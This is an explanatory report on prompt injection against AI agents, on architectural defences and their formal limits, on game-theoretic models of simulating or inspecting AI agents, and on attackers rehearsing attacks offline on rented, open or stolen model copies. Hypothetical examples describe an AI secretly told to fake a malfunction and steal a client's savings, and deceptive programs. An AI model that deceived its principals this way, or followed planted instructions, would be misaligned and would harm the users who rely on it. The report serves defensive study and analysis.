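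Retries matter for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as email or a web browser. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred.

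If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The actual figures are probably lower because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success in half of all situations and no chance in the other half. The average success rate is 5% per attempt, but even after 100 attempts the attacker succeeds in only half of the situations. Assuming independence therefore overstates how much an attacker gains from retries when some situations are secure.

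Newer models resist prompt injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, while attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on the first attempt and 20.0% within 15. The agent's environment matters at least as much. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

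A low attack success rate in a test does not guarantee security. In a post on his weblog (2026) about 6,000 attack attempts that had all failed, the programmer Simon Willison warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. He advised against using such agents where an attack could do irreversible damage.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

A second line of defence assumes that the attacker will deceive the agent. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan's essay *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025) supports this assumption by explaining that a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and nothing in the stream marks which parts the model should treat as instructions. In a contest that Dziemian (2026) describes, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least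 one attack succeeded against every model.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that limits the damage a prompt injection can do. Suppose a user asks her agent to find the plumber's quote in her email and send it to her landlord. One language model, the planner, receives only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the plumber's latest email, extracts the quote and sends it to the landlord's address in her address book. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the quote. The planner never receives the email or the extracted quote. If the email contains a hidden instruction to send the user's bank statements to a stranger, the second model may be completely fooled, but it can only return a false quote, and the program has no step that opens the bank statements.

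*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that systems of this kind also label data by origin and check the labels before each action. Anything the agent derives from untrusted data counts as untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document and Bob, Carla and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both. The system then applies fixed rules, such as sending data only to people with permission to read it, or taking an important action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. If an action would break a rule, the system blocks it or asks the user to approve it.

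This protection applies Kerckhoffs's principle to actions. If the labels and rules are right, no hidden text can cause a forbidden action, even if the attacker has a perfect model of every part of the system.

The guarantee depends on the details of the software. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the planner writes its programs in a restricted form of Python, a language with features that make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. The guarantee also doesn't rule out false data. *PlanGuard* (2026) describes a similar defence, in which an isolated planner lists the actions the user's request calls for. An attacker who knows the whole design still can't change the list, because the planner never reads outside material. But if the agent is asked to pay an invoice and has to take the account number from it, an attacker may still be able to supply a false number.

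### The cost in completed tasks

These restrictions also stop agents from doing some legitimate work. Kolluri and colleagues cite the CaMeL paper and a paper on a related system, FIDES, for reductions in task completion of up to 30% on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on what the agent finds along the way, so the system has trouble with requests such as "do what my manager's email asks". FIDES lets the planner read the hidden content, but the rules then treat its later decisions as untrusted.

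Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it allows the restricted agent no human help but assumes that someone will approve everything the unrestricted agent does. In practice, many agents must ask before taking any important action. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that always had to ask completed 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. Their own system, Prudentia, tells the planner the rules so that it can plan around them, and it completed 59.1%.

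Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email. If the email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. In tests with another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8 across all completed tasks) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%).

No attack succeeded in the AgentDojo tests, partly because the researchers assumed that a person would notice and refuse any action that came from an attack. They acknowledge that people who see too many approval requests begin to approve them without looking. An adversary that can simulate both the agent and the user could write an email that this particular user will vouch for.

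On a second benchmark, WASP, the defence did not rely on approvals. Attacks diverted an unrestricted agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website, but never diverted Prudentia, which also completed at least as many tasks. However, the tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never had to read what strangers had written.

Other recent designs face the same trade-off. In tests of *CapLite* (2026), a defence for agents built on small language models, removing the component that checks the agent's actions raised task completion by 5.6 points when there were no attacks, but let 106 of 7,432 attacks (1.4%) succeed. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that a general-purpose agent must be able to revise its plan as it learns more, and concedes that untrusted data can then influence the plan. *Twin Agent* (2026) allows a little of this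 influence by having one model explore untrusted material and send only short hints to another model, which acts on them. Longer hints make the agent more useful but less secure. The design did well in tests, but has not been proven to withstand stronger attacks.

### What the guarantees cover

A security guarantee applies only to the contest between attacker and agent that its designers defined. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves one such guarantee, using a computer program to check every step. In the simplest case, an agent follows a fixed plan, and when it first reads untrusted material, it permanently loses every tool that an attacker could use through a hidden instruction. The proof compares this agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted material. The real agent is "relatively secure" if, whenever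 an attacker can use it to tell two values of the user's data apart, some input to the reference agent would also tell them apart.

Dongol lets the attacker choose which texts the model treats as instructions and when it obeys them. An adversary that simulates the model could only predict these things, so in this respect the proof covers a stronger opponent. But it assumes that each hidden instruction triggers a single action, and that when the model obeys doesn't depend on the user's secrets or on which actions the system has refused. The system's restriction on actions also prevents the agent from doing some useful tasks, such as answering an email after reading it. The definition of security doesn't measure this loss, so an agent that could do nothing would satisfy it.

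A serious leak can also satisfy the definition. Suppose the agent normally lets a stranger guess a secret number once and replies "right" or "wrong", but a hidden instruction makes it send the number itself. Dongol points out that this counts as relatively secure, because for any two numbers, some guess would have told them apart. With 100 equally likely numbers, the stranger should have had a 1% chance of learning the number but instead learns it for certain.

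Other guarantees fail when the attacker can observe more than the designers assumed. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves the exact text of a reply, and the system lets the agent send one message, which must match that text. A hidden instruction tells the agent to try to send private data first. If the data differ from the approved text, the system blocks the message and the approved reply goes out on schedule. If they are identical, the message goes out one step early. An attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing, but one who can also time them learns whether the private data match the reply.

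Dongol lists seven conditions that the software around the agent must meet. For example, displaying a reply must not load an image from the attacker's server, and a new session must clear everything the model retains from untrusted material. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers doesn't count as a trusted source. The proof doesn't cover a system that breaks one of these conditions, or attack routes that nobody has listed. An adversary with a copy of the whole system, including the browser and the calendar, can search it for such gaps instead of attacking the part the proof covers.

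## The view that being simulated can benefit the simulated agent

A company that sells an AI agent may want customers to simulate the agent before they rely on it. Customers who can see in advance that the agent will behave well may trust it with work they would otherwise withhold. On this view, prediction hurts an agent when the predictor is an enemy, but many predictors are customers, partners or employers, who gain when the agent behaves well.

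### Checking an AI before trusting it

Kovařík and colleagues (2023) analyze this with a game about trust. Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have told the AI to defect by pretending to malfunction while it moves all $150,000 to Bobble. Once Alice has handed over her savings, Bobble earns more by defecting. Alice expects this and turns down the offer, so neither gains anything.

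Bobble then shares part of the AI's source code. Alice can now pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a closed test environment, which shows her exactly what it will do (exact-move simulation). The model assumes that the AI can't tell a test from the real thing, or can't act on the difference. If Alice simulates the AI, she hires it only if it cooperates in the test. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

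| Alice's choice | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Simulate, then decide | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the cooperative equilibrium, Alice and Bobble both choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. It would not be stable for Alice to check every time and Bobble always to cooperate, because Alice could then save 7 by not checking, and if she didn't check, Bobble would gain by defecting.

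Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. Alice expects 25(1 − d) − 100d if she trusts blindly and 25(1 − d) − 7 if she simulates first. The two are equal when 100d = 7, so Bobble defects 7% of the time. Now let t be the probability that Alice trusts blindly. Bobble gets 25 from cooperating, whether or not Alice checks. If it defects, it gets 150 when Alice trusts blindly and 0 when she checks, because the check exposes the defection, so it expects 150t. The two are equal when t = 25/150 = 1/6, so Alice simulates with probability 5/6.

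Alice's expected payoff is 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250, and Bobble's is higher, at $25,000. Without simulation, both got nothing. Bobble's guaranteed minimum is also nothing, because Alice can always walk out. So habryka's conclusion that a simulated agent can count on little more than its minimum doesn't hold here.

If simulating costs c thousand dollars, the same calculation gives a defection rate of c/100 and a payoff for Alice of 25 − 1.25c, which is positive when c is below 20. A lower cost makes Bobble defect less often, but Alice still checks at a rate of 5/6, because that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Bobble gets 25 for any c between 0 and 20, so it has a strong reason to make its code readable enough to bring the cost below $20,000, but no reason in this model to lower it further.

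The bad outcome is still possible. If Alice believes Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, checking costs her at least as much as she can expect to gain from it (at 72%, 0.28 × 25 = 7). So she walks out without checking, and Bobble has no reason to change.

The paper extends the good outcome to a class of games called generalised trust games. In these games, both players would do strictly better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could publicly commit to one action before the other player moved. For instance, Bobble would commit to cooperating, and each side would get 25 instead of 0. By Theorem 5, if simulating takes a small enough amount off the simulator's payoff, every such game has an equilibrium in which the simulator sometimes simulates and both players do strictly better than in any equilibrium without simulation. (The theorem excludes games in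 which the simulator has two equally good replies to an action and the simulated player cares which one it picks.) In that equilibrium, the simulated player mostly takes the action it would have committed to and occasionally deviates. The deviations become rarer as the amount taken off the simulator's payoff shrinks.

In practice, Alice also needs to know that the program she tested is the one that will handle her money. As Kovařík and colleagues point out, Bobble could give her false source code or change the code after sharing it. The model has only two players, so it leaves out the risk from third parties. If Bobble publishes the code to win Alice's trust, thieves can read it too and look for messages that would trick the AI into sending them her savings.

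### When the agent's random choices stay hidden

The gain may disappear if Alice learns only the probabilities with which the AI acts (mixed-strategy simulation). Kovařík and colleagues showed this in a 2024 paper using slightly different payoffs. Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If she lends the money and the robot cooperates, she and Bob each gain 20 (again in thousands of dollars). If the robot defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Simulating the robot costs her 2. With exact-move simulation, the earlier calculation gives an equilibrium in which Bob defects 2% of the time, Alice expects 17.6 and Bob expects 20.

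Now suppose a simulation tells Alice only that the robot cooperates with probability q. Trusting it is worth

20q − 100(1 − q) = 120q − 100

to her, which is at least zero if q is at least 100/120, or about 83.3%. A robot that always cooperates is therefore more honest than it has to be. If Bob replaces it with one that cooperates 83.3% of the time, Alice will still trust it after simulating, and Bob's payoff rises from 20 to about 33.3.

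Alice would need a cooperation rate of 102/120, or 85%, to recover the cost of the simulation. But by the time she decides whether to trust the robot, she has already spent that money, so she accepts anything above 83.3%. Bob knows this and sends a robot that cooperates no more often than that. Alice can foresee that simulating would only lose her the 2 it costs, so she doesn't simulate. Then nothing deters Bob from sending a robot that always defects, so Alice walks out.

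Exact-move simulation works better because it lets Alice catch each defection whenever it would happen, while mixed-strategy simulation only lets her accept or reject the robot as a whole. Bob loses his 20 here because of the kind of hidden random draw that protects a player in matching pennies. He would do better with a robot that has no hidden source of randomness, provided Alice can verify this.

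The same paper proves a more general result for games in which the simulated player sees the simulator's choice before acting. If the simulated player never picks a response when another would be better for both, mixed-strategy simulation can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players than the original game.

An option to trust the robot partially restores the gain. Suppose Alice can secretly register her business in a place with higher taxes and safer banks, and the robot can't tell that she has done so. If the robot cooperates, she and Bob now gain only 10 each, but if it defects, she loses only 25 and Bob gains 25. Partial trust is worth 10q − 25(1 − q) = 35q − 25 to her. She prefers full trust if

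120q − 100 ≥ 35q − 25,

which means that q must be at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. (The paper prints 83.5% and 88.3% for the two thresholds, but its payoffs give 83.3% and 88.2%.) Full trust is worth much more to Bob than partial trust, so he keeps the robot at 88.2%. At that rate, Alice gets about 5.9 from trusting it, which more than covers the simulation.

In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot but occasionally sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes trusts partially without simulating, and otherwise simulates and then either trusts fully or walks out. Simulating saves her 25 whenever Bob has sent the robot that always defects, so it is worth exactly its price of 2 if he sends that robot 8% of the time. The corresponding calculation for Bob implies that Alice simulates about 31% of the time. Alice expects about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. Both are better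 off than without simulation, although Alice gets much less than she would if she could predict exact moves.

Partial trust helps in this way only if it offers a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust does. Here the ratio is 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust. The general theorem also requires that full trust in a cooperative robot be valuable enough to Bob.

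### When simulation leaves someone worse off

The simulated player can also gain at the simulator's expense. The payoffs of one game in the 2023 paper fit a restaurant and a diner. The restaurant chooses a plain or fancy kitchen, and the diner orders a snack or a tasting menu. The diner gets 2 from a snack in the plain kitchen, 1 from a tasting menu in the fancy kitchen and 0 otherwise. The restaurant gets 1 from selling a snack and 3 from selling a tasting menu, minus 1 if the kitchen is fancy.

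If the diner orders without knowing which kitchen is in use, the restaurant keeps the plain one, because it is cheaper whatever the diner orders. The diner expects this and orders a snack, which gives the diner a payoff of 2 and the restaurant 1. If the diner always looks at the kitchen before ordering, the restaurant switches to the fancy one. The diner then does best with the tasting menu, but gets only 1, while the restaurant gets 2. The diner would therefore prefer to be unable to look. If the diner can choose whether to look, and looking doesn't reduce the diner's payoff, both outcomes are equilibria.

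In other games both players lose, as in the joint venture with the four-letter password. With 200 for a theft, −999 for a wrong guess and 100 for leaving the money alone, guessing is worthwhile only if

200p − 999(1 − p) ≥ 100,

where p is the chance of guessing correctly. This requires p to be at least 91.7%. But if exact-move simulation costs less than 100, theft pays. It would leave the owner with −10, because the owner has given up other opportunities, so the owner refuses the venture and both get 0 instead of 100. They would both support a reliable ban on simulation.

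The venture fails because the simulation reveals the owner's password as well as their intentions. Kovařík and colleagues add such a password to the partial-trust game and let Bob opt out. Mixed-strategy simulation still makes both players better off, because Bob can draw the password at random. With exact-move simulation, Bob opts out, which leaves both worse off than if nobody could simulate. Whether hidden randomness helps the simulated agent therefore depends on whether it hides a secret, such as the password, or an occasional betrayal.

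Simulation never helps the simulated player in a zero-sum game. Both papers prove that for games in general, deciding whether it will help is computationally hard, meaning that no known method stays fast on every game as the games get larger.

### Programs that read each other

In the games so far, only one side could simulate the other. If both sides are programs, each may be able to read the other's code. The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in the ordinary game both defect.

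In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player submits a different program instead, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

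Tennenholtz also proved a much more general theorem, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could achieve by some choice of strategies, as long as no player gets less than the others could force on them. With two players, that limit is the guaranteed minimum. So when two agents can read each other completely, the guaranteed minimum is only the lowest of a wide range of possible payoffs.

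Requiring an exact copy is fragile. If one player adds a comment to the program, the two programs defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Critch studies a more robust program, FairBot, that cooperates if it can find a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots can cooperate with each other, but Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked at first expected them to run out of proofs to check and defect.

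Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. By this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if statement S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If S has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. Anyone who reads the code can prove this, so by Löb's theorem S has a proof, and the programs find it. Critch proves a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which shows that real programs can cooperate this way if the limit is high enough.

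Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, prove that no opponent can exploit a program of this kind. The program cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent will cooperate, so it never ends up with 0, even against an adversary that has read all its code. This holds for any limit on the length of the proofs it can check, provided it accepts only valid proofs.

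The same paper shows how easily such programs can surprise their designers. One program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. If it can check proofs of only 10 characters, a program that always defects exploits it, because no proof of the defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects as well. With a high enough limit, however, two copies of this program defect against each other, for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) reduces the guesswork by giving computer-checked proofs of the outcome for every pairing in a library of eight programs. People wrote some of the proofs, and an agent built on language models wrote others.

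It may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of an opponent that is a large neural network. Caspar Oesterheld's alternative to proofs, described by Cooper and colleagues, is a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends as soon as one of them cooperates immediately. If ε is 5%, a chain contains 20 runs on average. An opponent that always defects gets 3 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, or 1.1 on average, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

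With three players, each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. They prove that the programs can then sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than the level the other players could force them down to.

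Some of these outcomes can't be reached without shared random numbers. In one of their examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off with the gold gets 14, unless both of the others have hired lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate's program runs off at random three quarters of the time. It also runs off in three quarters of the simulations run by each of the other two programs, but those simulations are independent, so both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. The first pirate then averages 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating, so randomness that the others can't predict makes betrayal profitable, as it did with Bob's robot.

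Most of this is still theory. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observed that mutual transparency between agents had "yet to find practical applications". Language models may make it more practical, because they can write code and interpret code whose behaviour is hard to prove formally. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs to play against each other, and found that some were cooperative, some maximised their own payoff and some were deceptive. Deceptive programs are a serious problem here because an approximate interpreter may misunderstand the code.

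### Simulations inside simulations

Two agents can also learn to trust each other by watching simulations of themselves. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, imagine a device that simulates two AI agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and shows both of them the result before they play. After watching a single simulation, the agents still defect, because they know that they are real and that the other agent can no longer react to their choice.

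Suppose instead that the simulated agents also have a device, on which they watch a further simulation, and so on down. To stop this going on forever, the device has, say, a 1% chance of not running each new simulation. The agents at the bottom play without having seen anything, the agents above them watch them and then play, and so on up to the real agents. Only the real agents' choices affect the payoffs. An agent can see how many simulations are running below it but not how many are above it.

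An agent that has to choose therefore has only a 1% chance of being real. Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen someone defect in a simulation. With Critch's payoffs, an agent that breaks this rule gains 1 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above see the defection and defect too, so the real agents get 1 each instead of 2. On average, defecting changes the agent's payoff by 0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.98. Cooperation is stable as long as the device refuses at most half the time.

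Kovarik and colleagues prove that any game played this way is strategically equivalent to the same game repeated with an uncertain number of rounds. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. By a well-known result for repeated games, if the device refuses rarely enough, the agents can therefore sustain any achievable payoffs that give each agent strictly more than the others could hold it to.

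The method has two practical advantages. First, the agents need to see only each other's behaviour, not each other's code. Kovarik and colleagues note that a person can show that they plan no betrayal without revealing the password to their bank account. Second, the agent cooperates because the other agent may be watching, so the method avoids a dispute in decision theory over whether an agent should cooperate merely because a similar agent is likely to make the same choice.

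However, some stable outcomes are unfair. One agent could insist that whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by 10, it defects while the other cooperates. It would then average about 2.1 and the other about 1.8. Kovarik and colleagues expect that agents will use such a device only if both do better than they would without it. That is reasonable, since the device needs their consent, but it guarantees very little, because an agent that would otherwise get 1 should consent even to a deal that gives it 1.01.

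### Refusing threats

A reputation for refusing can protect an agent, much as a reputation for honesty can. In *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, Pruss (2015) describes John, who blackmails Patrick and can guarantee that he will never do it again. Patrick pays because he follows causal decision theory, which tells people to choose the act with the best effects. But John is very good at predicting Patrick. If Patrick were the sort of person who refuses, John would have foreseen this and not risked blackmailing him.

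Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, recommends refusing in such cases. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who disputes the theory, its supporters judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how well the agent fares with it, and people who refuse fare better because they receive fewer threats. But someone who has already received a threat would lose less by paying. Supporters answer that a perfect predictor would never have threatened someone certain to refuse, so the situation could not arise. This answer is sound for perfect predictors, but real threateners make mistakes.

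The argument also requires that the victim refuse reliably and that the threat cost something to make. If a blackmailer demands $10 and making the threat costs $1, the threat is profitable on average whenever the victim pays more than 10% of the time. Someone who sends the same threat to a million email addresses at almost no cost needs only a few people to pay, and has no reason to predict what each recipient will do.

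Suppose a share s of blackmailers would threaten anyone, because they predict badly or don't care what they predict. Every blackmailer demands 10 and will do 50 of harm to anyone who refuses. An agent that always pays attracts every blackmailer and loses 10 to each. An agent that always refuses deters the rest and loses an average of 50s per blackmailer. Refusing is better if s is below 10/50, or 20%. In general, s must be smaller than the demand divided by the harm. A mugger with a knife wants a wallet and can kill, so the demand divided by the harm is tiny. Handing over the wallet therefore makes sense even if almost all muggers could predict a refusal.

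A threatener can exploit this by appearing irrational enough to carry out a threat at its own expense. The contest then resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. According to Kovařík and colleagues, if one driver is certain to simulate the other, only the equilibrium that favours the simulated driver survives. The simulated driver goes straight, and the simulator foresees this and swerves. But their model assumes that a simulator always chooses the best reply to what it has seen and never carries out a threat that would hurt itself, so it excludes irrational threateners. They acknowledge that this assumption limits how widely their results apply.

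## The view that undetected offline search is the main danger

Bobble knew that Alice might test its AI, which kept the AI mostly honest. An attacker would rather test a copy in secret, where failed attempts go unnoticed. On this view, secret testing is the most dangerous thing an adversary gains from simulating an agent.

### Guessing live and guessing from a stolen file

Passwords are the best-understood case. A well-run website stores a hash of each password, computed with a one-way function, rather than the password itself. When someone logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who has the file of hashes can run the same check on their own computer, with as many guesses as they like.

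Suppose a password consists of eight random lowercase letters. There are 26^8, or about 2.1 × 10^11, possibilities. An attacker at the login page can try very few of them, because the site can count failures and lock the account. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes rules on this in its guideline SP 800-63B, whose current edition is *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025). One part of it, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, requires sites to disable a password after at most 100 wrong guesses in a row. A hundred guesses succeed with probability

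100 / (2.1 × 10^11) ≈ 5 × 10^−10,

or about one in two billion.

Nobody counts the guesses a thief makes against a stolen password file. At 10^10 guesses a second, the thief can try all the possibilities in about 21 seconds. If the site used a deliberately slow hash that limits the thief to 10^4 guesses a second, the same search takes about 242 days. On average, the thief finds the password halfway through the search. These speeds are illustrative, and real ones depend on the hash and the thief's hardware.

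| Random lowercase letters | Chance that 100 live guesses succeed | Full search at 10^10 guesses a second | Full search at 10^4 guesses a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 × 10^−10 | 21 seconds | 242 days |
| 15 | 6 × 10^−20 | 5,300 years | 5.3 billion years |

Eight letters are far more than enough at the login page, so a longer password matters only if someone steals the password file. NIST requires at least 15 characters when a password is the only protection, and at least eight when the user must also prove their identity in another way.

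Most people don't choose passwords at random, so thieves try likely ones first. Sites must therefore reject common passwords, but NIST advises against very long lists of forbidden ones, because the lists only need to cover what an attacker could try before the account locks. A thief with the password file can try far more guesses. An earlier edition of NIST's guideline, *Authenticators and Verifiers*, acknowledged that passwords would have to be considerably longer to resist offline guessing, and that people might still pick guessable ones. It therefore made the site responsible for as much of the protection as possible.

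The site's main defense is a slow hash. An honest user hardly notices a small delay at login, but the thief faces the same delay on every guess. This protection weakens as computers get faster, and a thief can also buy more of them. A thousand machines would cut the 242 days to about six hours. NIST therefore recommends making the hash as slow as is practical and slowing it further as computers improve.

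### Four conditions

The password example suggests a general rule. Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen input is an exploit. If tries are independent, n of them find at least one exploit with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n,

which is close to np when np is small. Suppose the agent's defences allow m live tries, and the adversary can afford M tries on a copy. Let q be the chance that an attack which works on the copy also works on the real agent. Without the copy, the adversary succeeds with probability of about mp. With it, one real attempt succeeds with probability

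q × (1 − (1 − p)^M).

The copy therefore makes a large difference if mp is far below 1, Mp is well above 1 and q isn't tiny. For the eight-letter password, mp is 5 × 10^−10, and a day of fast guessing covers every possibility about 4,000 times. If the owner hasn't changed the password, q is 1.

The copy doesn't have to be perfect, because the adversary can also use the live tries that the defences allow. If q is only 10%, an adversary who finds 20 different attacks on the copy and tries them all on the real agent succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. This again assumes independence, and if the copy differs from the agent in some way that matters to all 20 attacks, they will all fail.

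Offline search is the main danger when four conditions hold at the same time:

- The live defences depend on noticing failed attempts and reacting to them.
- The copy keeps behaving like the real agent until the attack.
- The search is feasible on the copy, but not within the limits on live attempts.
- One success is enough for the adversary.

Practising in private may gain the adversary nothing if the defences don't depend on detecting attacks, as with a cash machine's daily limit. It is also pointless if nobody is watching the real target. A thief can spend an hour trying all 1,000 combinations of a padlock on a shed in the woods, and doesn't need to copy the lock first.

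An attacker's copy can become useless once it stops matching the real system, as one-time codes show. NIST requires that a code sent to a user's phone work only once and expire within ten minutes. If a thief steals the site's record of the code and needs an hour to work out the code from it, the code will already have expired.

Some secrets, such as 15 random letters, are too hard to find even by searching a copy, while others are easy enough to guess live. If the secret is somebody's birthday, there are at most 366 possibilities, and 100 live guesses succeed about 27% of the time. The login page is therefore unsafe even if the thief never steals the file, though stealing it would improve the thief's chances.

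The conclusion also fails if the adversary needs many successes. Suppose each stolen account at a café holds one free coffee. A thief who wants to make a living this way must use thousands of accounts, and the café can notice the pattern and cancel the rest, even though it never detected the guessing. Similarly, a bank can still stop a theft if it holds large transfers for a day and phones the customer before releasing them.

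These conditions don't cover attacks that work without search. A fraudster who sets up a fake login page can get people to type in their passwords, and neither a slow hash nor a longer password prevents this. NIST states that passwords don't resist this kind of fraud. Offline search is the main danger only after the designers have dealt with these easier attacks.

### Getting a copy of an AI agent

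Many AI agents run on the same few language models, and anyone can rent access to most of these. Someone who wants to attack a company's email agent can rent the model it uses, write instructions like those the company probably gave it, and connect it to a fake mailbox. The attacker can then try hidden messages until one works, and the company can't see any of this.

Offline trials are cheap. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, estimated in a study of how to protect AI models that running a leading model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (pieces of words). At that price, 100,000 trials of 2,000 tokens each would cost less than $1,000.

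In tests of Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks succeeded 63% of the time within a hundred live attempts, so a copy would help an adversary mainly against a company that reacts to the first few failures. A copy is more valuable against newer models. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, or about 0.13% per attempt if attempts were independent. At that rate, ten live attempts would succeed just over 1% of the time, while 10,000 trials on a copy would almost always find an attack that works. The real gap is probably smaller, because attempts aren't independent. Better resistance to live attacks is still useful, but it makes offline search a larger part of the remaining danger.

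If an adversary tests its attacks on a rented model, the target can't see the tests, but the company that runs the model can. That company can look for customers who keep testing hidden instructions and close their accounts. This report later discusses the evidence on how well that works. Such monitoring can't work if the adversary runs a public, stolen or imitation model on its own computers.

#### Public models

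Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how a model responds. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that users can remove such a model's safety restrictions and run it on their own hardware, where the developer can't easily see what they do with it. An adversary with the weights can also calculate which changes to a text push the model towards a particular response, instead of guessing.

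RAND's study excludes public models, because guarding particular copies has no value once the weights are public. Designers of an agent built on a public model therefore have to follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the adversary has the model.

Defenders can use public models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the safety restrictions on leading closed models blocked some of the company's investigation because they misclassified the work as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. In a July 2026 letter described by CBS News, more than 70 companies argued that open models help people find and repair vulnerabilities. A defender can also run the same offline search as an attacker, and with a better copy of the agent, since it knows the agent's exact instructions and tools. But an attacker needs only one serious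 weakness that the defender has not found and repaired.

#### Stolen models

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights that a developer keeps private. Some exploit software errors, and others involve bribing an employee or finding a poorly guarded backup. RAND also defined five security levels, each meant to withstand a more capable class of attacker, from amateurs to the best-funded state operations. It noted that a thief needs only computing power and the model's basic design to use stolen weights without restrictions or monitoring. RAND was mainly concerned about misuse of the model itself, but the lack of monitoring would also let a thief rehearse attacks on other people's agents.

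A developer has a better chance of noticing someone copying a large model's weights than someone copying a password file. RAND estimated that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a password file can be small enough to send in an email.

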